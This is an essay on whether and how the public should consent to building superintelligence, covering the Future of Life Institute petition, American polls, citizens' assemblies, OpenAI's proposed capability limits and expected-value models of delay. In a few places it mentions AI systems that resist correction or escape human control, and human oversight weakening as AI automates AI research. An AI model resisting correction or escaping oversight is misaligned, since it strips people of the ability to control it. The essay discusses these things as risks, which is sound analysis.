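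People have knowingly built terribly dangerous technologies before. In 1949 the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, advising the American government on the hydrogen bomb, called it "a danger to humanity as a whole", but their advice was secret, so the public could not respond. Today's warnings are on podcasts and company websites, and anyone can name the companies and ask them to stop. This is a difference of degree, since the bomb also had a few identifiable makers, but it removes the old excuses that nobody could have known and that there was nobody to ask.

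OpenAI has partly accepted the point. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (2026) says that whether to pursue fully autonomous self-improvement must depend on "informed democratic choices" and on keeping human control. Two months later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, a kind of limit that mill owners had no reason to propose for looms.

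### Pace and control in late 2026

By September 2026, AI was doing a substantial part of the work of improving AI. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the company's own estimate of Claude's share. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that AI agents at OpenAI were doing three days' work for every day worked by the human researchers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called AI an "alien mind" and said he hoped for a slowdown.

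AI that does more of the work can't necessarily do it alone. Narayanan notes that Anthropic put the highest level of automation on its chart at 0%. He adds that AI now writes nearly all the code at many software companies, yet they still need engineers and have sped up only moderately. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) asked leading AI agents to do open-ended research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. Agents do much better when a computer can check the answer, so how much this weakness matters depends on how much of AI research can be checked that way.

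The public can't easily find out how fast the research is moving. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had unusual access to Anthropic when it studied the question for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Even with that evidence, researchers at both organisations were quite unsure what it meant. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give outside evaluators regular access. That would help, but it could still leave the public uninformed, as it was during the Second World War, when only a few members of Congress knew what the Manhattan Project's money was for.

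Human control could weaken as AI takes over more of AI research. OpenAI wrote in September that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening yet, but that a careless attempt at it could leave people unable to oversee research they no longer understood. Even if people can control today's models, that is weak evidence that they could control the successors those models help build.

### If progress is slow

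Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast it will get there. This distinction helps here because some of the differences between superintelligence and earlier transitions depend on speed and others don't.

Hanson's doubling times matter only if growth accelerates that sharply. The claim that AI will improve itself faster than any government can respond is also a forecast, and Narayanan gives serious reasons to doubt it. If both forecasts are wrong, AI could resemble electricity for decades, and parliaments could regulate it as it developed.

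Whatever the pace of progress, people can still name and question the builders. Slower progress makes it easier to ask for the public's consent, because it weakens the argument that there is no time. People could still gradually lose influence if progress were slow, but only if AI became a cheaper substitute for them in most kinds of work. That is also a forecast, though a less dramatic one. A slow loss might even be harder to resist, because no single year would seem like the time to object.

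The danger that a system could resist correction depends on its capabilities and goals, and hardly at all on when it is built. If nobody builds superintelligence until 2070, researchers will have had longer to study weaker systems, and voters longer to decide whether to allow it. But a superintelligence that nobody can switch off would be as permanent in 2070 as in 2030. A British voter born today can still help elect a government that scraps the country's nuclear warheads, whereas someone born after people had lost control of a superintelligence could not reverse that loss by voting.

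## What a demand for prior consent can reasonably require

If people could lose control of a superintelligence for good, the public's only chance to refuse it would come before it was built. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published a petition that would give the public that chance. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until it has "strong public buy-in".

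The petition's first signatories, who otherwise had little in common, included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. By July 2026 the petition had 71,390 signatures, or only about one person in 115,000 worldwide.

Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes one signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, calling the prohibition "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures". His description covers the condition of scientific consensus but omits public buy-in. If buy-in is a separate condition, the public could refuse a superintelligence that every expert considered safe.

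The petition doesn't define buy-in. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, recounts the argument that followed. The policy analyst Dean Ball objected that any workable version of the petition "would not feel nice to sign", because enforcing it might take a global body with almost unchecked power. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Tegmark is right about campaigns, but a law needs definitions. Britain's factory inspectors could enforce the 1833 Act because Parliament had settled on an age.

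"Buy-in" is also a weaker word than "consent", since a company could win strong buy-in through advertising without offering the public a choice. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, remembers hearing there that "we need to sell the public on AGI" or people would be angry and not allow it.

### Whose agreement, and to what

Requiring everyone to agree before companies build superintelligence would give each person a veto. From 1652, a single deputy in Poland's parliament could end a session and void everything it had passed, and foreign governments bribed deputies to do so. A unanimity rule also favours whatever happens by default. If everyone had to agree before a government could stop the companies, one supporter could keep them going.

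A reasonable demand must therefore be for democratic authorization, in which some people are outvoted. But no electorate includes everyone a superintelligence would affect. Suppose most Americans voted to build one and most Indians voted against it. If each country decided for itself, the Indian vote would not protect India, since a system that escaped human control in California would be as dangerous in Delhi. If every government had a veto, Tuvalu, with about ten thousand people, could block the project even if the rest of the world wanted it.

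An agreement between the United States and China would be easier to reach and would cover most of the leading laboratories. But only about a fifth of the world's people live in those two countries, and Chinese citizens cannot vote their government out. Such an agreement could make everyone safer, as nuclear weapons treaties did, but most of humanity would not have approved it.

What voters are asked matters as much as who votes. Voters could be asked whether anyone may ever build superintelligence, whether companies may build it once scientists agree it is safe, or whether one company may train one particular system. A person could sensibly answer no, yes and no. The choice of options can also matter a great deal, as in Sweden's 1980 referendum on nuclear power, which had no option for keeping it.

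### What Americans have told pollsters

The Future of Life Institute released a poll along with its petition. The firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, and the results are in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", and read that supporters expected enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks.

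Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* breaks the institute's headline figure of 64% into 30% who thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI and 34% who would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. The institute's other headline figure was the 5% who wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible.

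Bryson Gillette counted 16% of respondents as "bought in", because they favoured either speed or development through normal business processes, and classed another 16% as ambiguous. When Tegmark says that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", he counts all of the 95% as opponents, including those who would leave the matter to business.

The same answers suggest what might happen if scientists did agree that superintelligence was safe. If the 34% then joined everyone who was bought in or ambiguous, support would reach 66%. That would be well above a simple majority but just short of two thirds, so the result could depend on how "strong" is defined.

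Better-informed people seemed more worried. Among the highest scorers on a test of what AI can already do, 79% called possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of the lowest scorers. This is some evidence against the idea that the public objects out of ignorance. But respondents gained points for recognising that AI can deceive people, so the test may have partly measured worry rather than knowledge.

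Later polls asked different questions. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a survey by the polling firm Blue Rose Research, and *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports one by Bryson Gillette. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a poll that the news agency AP commissioned. Common Dreams covers a poll on a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar.

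| Pollster, time of poll or report | American sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Companies building AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything" | 58% opposed |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | More than 1,300 likely voters | The Sanders-Casar bill to pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence | 68% for, 25% against |
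| AP-NORC, October 2026 | Adults | The speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Blue Rose, November 2026 | Slightly more than 2,000 adults | Pressing a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% would press it |
| Blue Rose, November 2026 | The same adults | Whether superintelligent AI agents should exist | 45% wanted none |

The Blue Rose answers are hard to reconcile. More people would press the button to stop AI now than wanted no superintelligent agents at all, even though stopping AI would also prevent superintelligence. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* had reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* found that support for government oversight among 1,007 likely voters surveyed in June 2026 ranged from 59% to 78%, depending on how the question described it.

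Blue Rose's earlier work gives some reason for caution. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), by the technology-policy think tank ITIF, criticises a previous survey that tested a political advertisement claiming AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. ITIF says that figure has no credible basis. This doesn't discredit the November results, but an unfamiliar question about a magic button deserves less weight than a plain one about building superintelligence.

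### Why a poll is not consent

Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, said that AI developers had never asked humanity whether their work was acceptable. "We did", he added, "and they think it's unacceptable". But the institute had surveyed only 2,000 people, all in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population.

A larger sample would not turn a poll into consent. Respondents know that their answers authorize nothing, so they have little reason to think hard about the consequences of getting their way. They spend minutes on a survey, whereas the Cambridge residents who reviewed genetic engineering spent 100 hours. The sponsor chooses the question, and nobody has to act on the answer. Polls can also be wrong about how the same people would vote, as Austria's government discovered in 1978.

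Polls are better at showing that consent is missing than that it has been given. Anyone who claims that the public has tacitly accepted superintelligence must explain why 58% of registered voters told a pollster they opposed building it. Even if 58% had been in favour, no company would have had permission to build it, just as a politician who leads in the polls still has to wait for the election.

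American respondents to the 2025 poll also didn't ask to decide everything themselves. They preferred to leave decisions about superhuman AI to international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific bodies. When a public chooses to delegate a decision, it can set the terms and take the power back, unlike under the guardianship Robert Dahl criticised. Taking that power back might be impossible once a superintelligence existed, so the public would have to limit the experts' authority before then.

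### A global citizens' assembly

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slower progress in AI, and Sam Altman agreed within hours. Landemore and her co-author Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, argued that this would not end the race, because the American and Chinese governments each fear that the other will pull ahead. They compare the situation to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. They all prefer the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he expects the others to leave.

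Trust matters because two governments that both prefer a slowdown may still race if neither is sure enough that the other will go slowly. Suppose a country gains 4 if both countries go slowly, 3 if it races (whatever the other does), and nothing if it goes slowly alone. If it thinks the other will go slowly with probability p, going slowly has an expected value of 4p, which is better than racing only if p is above three quarters.

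Landemore and Tang conclude that countries need a way to verify what their rivals are doing, and a witness everyone believes. Amodei and Altman have promised outside evaluators access to their systems, but a rival government has little reason to trust evaluators whom the laboratories bring in and who use the laboratories' definitions of danger. Landemore and Tang look instead to a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments.

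This would help only if they are right about what governments want. A government that values winning at 5 will race even if it is certain that its rival won't. Trump has resisted a slowdown because he thinks China would gain an advantage, and outsiders can't easily tell whether he is afraid of losing or wants to win.

A citizens' assembly would come closer to informed consent than a poll does, because its members could question experts and change their minds. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* recommends using assemblies to decide what a society values and how much risk it will bear, which are the judgements Dahl wanted citizens to make.

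If organisers drew an assembly of 1,000 people at random from the world's population, about 178 would live in India, 172 in China and 42 in the United States. Americans might not accept its decisions about their own companies with only 4% of the seats, and members from China might not feel free to contradict their government. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) proposed choosing citizens by lot to govern AI. They cite traditions of public participation such as New England town meetings and Brazilian participatory budgeting, none of which covers more than a region.

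Even a perfect sample of humanity would not have humanity's authorization, because the rest of the world would have taken no part in the choice. The sample's judgment would be evidence of what people would think if they had time to study the matter. In Cambridge, elected councillors voted after the residents reported. Parliaments could likewise vote on an assembly's findings, although this would leave out people whose parliaments are not freely elected.

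### Limits that the laboratories would agree among themselves

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published a proposal for keeping people in control. They want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which is roughly how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the proposal as something for AI laboratories to agree on.

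Neither of these principles gives the public a role. They leave open who would set the limits, who would judge the safeguards and who could refuse permission to continue. The word "evolving" also allows the limits to rise. The Canadian writer Stephen Downes was too harsh in calling the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits, because a rule that stops a company until it has demonstrated its safeguards could prevent a disaster even if the threshold later moves. But such a rule addresses only the petition's condition about safety and leaves out its condition about the public.

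Altman and Brockman once proposed a larger role for the public. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), they and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world's people should democratically decide the limits and default behaviour of AI systems, but admitted that they didn't know how to design a process for this. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* then defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group exchanges views, deliberates and decides transparently, so a limit agreed among a few companies would not qualify.

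The 2026 proposal often uses phrases such as "we must make deliberate choices". Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, complains that technology leaders keep talking this way about what "we" must decide. The limits could gain some democratic authorization if legislatures wrote them into law and could tighten them. Congress could go further and pass the Sanders-Casar bill, but that would bind only companies under American law, and a later Congress could repeal even a "permanent" ban.

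### What waiting is worth

Two arguments for delay often appear together, though a person can accept either one without the other. The first is that people should not take an irreversible step while they are still learning whether it is safe. The second is that nobody may expose the public to grave danger without its consent.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the argument from learning in 1974, using the example of developing a piece of wild land. They showed that when development is irreversible and better information is expected, keeping the option open has a value of its own, even to someone who doesn't mind risk. A planner who compares only average costs and benefits will develop too readily.

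Suppose building superintelligence now brings a gain of 20 with probability 0.9 and a loss of 100 with probability 0.1. On average it is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8, so building now looks better than never building, which is worth 0.

Waiting reduces the payoff by 5, and with probability q it reveals which outcome would follow. People then build only if the outcome would be good, gaining 20 in that case and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.9 × 20 = 18. If waiting reveals nothing, they build anyway, for an average of 8. The average payoff from waiting is therefore 18q + 8(1 − q) − 5, or 3 + 10q, which exceeds the 8 from building now only if q is above 0.5.

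Irreversibility does most of the work here, as changing the size of the loss shows.

| Loss if it goes wrong | Best choice without waiting | Worth of waiting | When waiting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, because people can undo most of the damage | Build, worth 17 | 12 + q | Never |
| 100 | Build, worth 8 | 3 + 10q | If q is above 0.5 |
| 1,000 | Don't build, worth 0 | 18q − 5 | If q is above about 0.28 |

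When people can repair their mistakes, they do better to build and then learn from what goes wrong, which is how most technologies have improved. When the loss is 1,000 and they learn nothing by waiting, they give up the project rather than gamble.

A lot then depends on q, which varies with how a pause is used. Researchers may learn a great deal if they spend it testing safety methods, but almost nothing if the laboratories stand idle. Some researchers think they can learn what they need only by working with more powerful systems, which would make q low for a complete halt. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also doubt that tests on weaker systems can settle the matter, but they expect such a large loss that a low q is a reason not to build at all.

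### Who may impose the risk

That calculation doesn't take consent into account. A woman alone on an island could use the calculation to decide whether to eat an unfamiliar mushroom now or watch for a week to see whether the monkeys eat it. But she would need a further justification to put the mushroom in other people's soup, however good the odds.

People impose risks on one another without asking. Anyone who drives to work slightly endangers every pedestrian on the way. Most of us accept this because the danger to each person is small, nearly everyone benefits from roads, elected governments set the rules, and an injured pedestrian can claim compensation. A company that builds a superintelligence with a 10% chance of killing everyone can't appeal to any of these reasons except perhaps the shared benefit.

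The public may value that benefit less than the builders do. Teslo points to a Blue Rose survey that asked about futures in which AI goes right, where 65% of respondents rejected a world without work and only 20% welcomed one. She concludes that people face a risk of extinction in exchange for a future most of them don't want. If the good outcome in the example is worth 5 to the public instead of 20, building now is worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −5.5, so the public could accept the experts' odds and still refuse.

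The two arguments can also lead to different conclusions. If q were 0.2, waiting would be worth 5 and building now 8, so the argument from learning would support building at once, but a company would still need permission to expose everyone else to the danger. If the public understood the odds and gave permission, the objection from consent would largely disappear, at least for those alive to vote, though building might still be unwise.

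### Nobody consented to delay either

Somebody dying of cancer could answer that she never agreed to wait. If superintelligence would cure her and a ban postpones it by ten years, she may die because of the ban. In the institute's own poll, 58% of respondents called ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to develop superhuman AI.

About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to 6 million deaths that it could have prevented. With 8.2 billion people alive, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 82 million lives on average. A year's delay would therefore save more lives than it lost if it cut that risk by more than about 0.07 percentage points, or about 0.7 points if superintelligence could prevent every death. So even someone who cares only about people now alive has reason to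 accept a delay that reduces the risk enough, but not one that leaves it unchanged.

The harm a delay does also depends on which work it stops. The Future of Life Institute's petition covers only superintelligence, so researchers could still use other AI to look for cancer drugs. The Sanders-Casar bill would also halt other "advanced" AI until a regulator had written rules, and the Blue Rose button would stop all progress. People who support these broader measures need to give the patient a stronger justification for the delay.

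Someone who delays a cure didn't cause the disease, while someone who builds a dangerous machine creates the danger. This difference has some weight, but it doesn't settle the matter, because a government that bans a treatment stops other people from helping, which is more than failing to help.

A better reply is that the patient can consent only for herself. With six months to live, she might reasonably accept a treatment with a 10% chance of killing her, and many doctors would respect her choice, but she can't accept the same risk on behalf of her neighbour's children. Her neighbours can't claim, though, that making her wait does her no harm.

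So the objection defeats any demand for everyone's consent, since neither building nor waiting could meet it, and people not yet born can't agree to either. But when every option imposes something on people who haven't agreed to it, those people, including the patient and her neighbours, have a claim to an equal say in which option they get, so the companies aren't entitled to choose for them. The patient might vote for a date by which the government must review the ban, or for government funding of the safety research that could end the wait.
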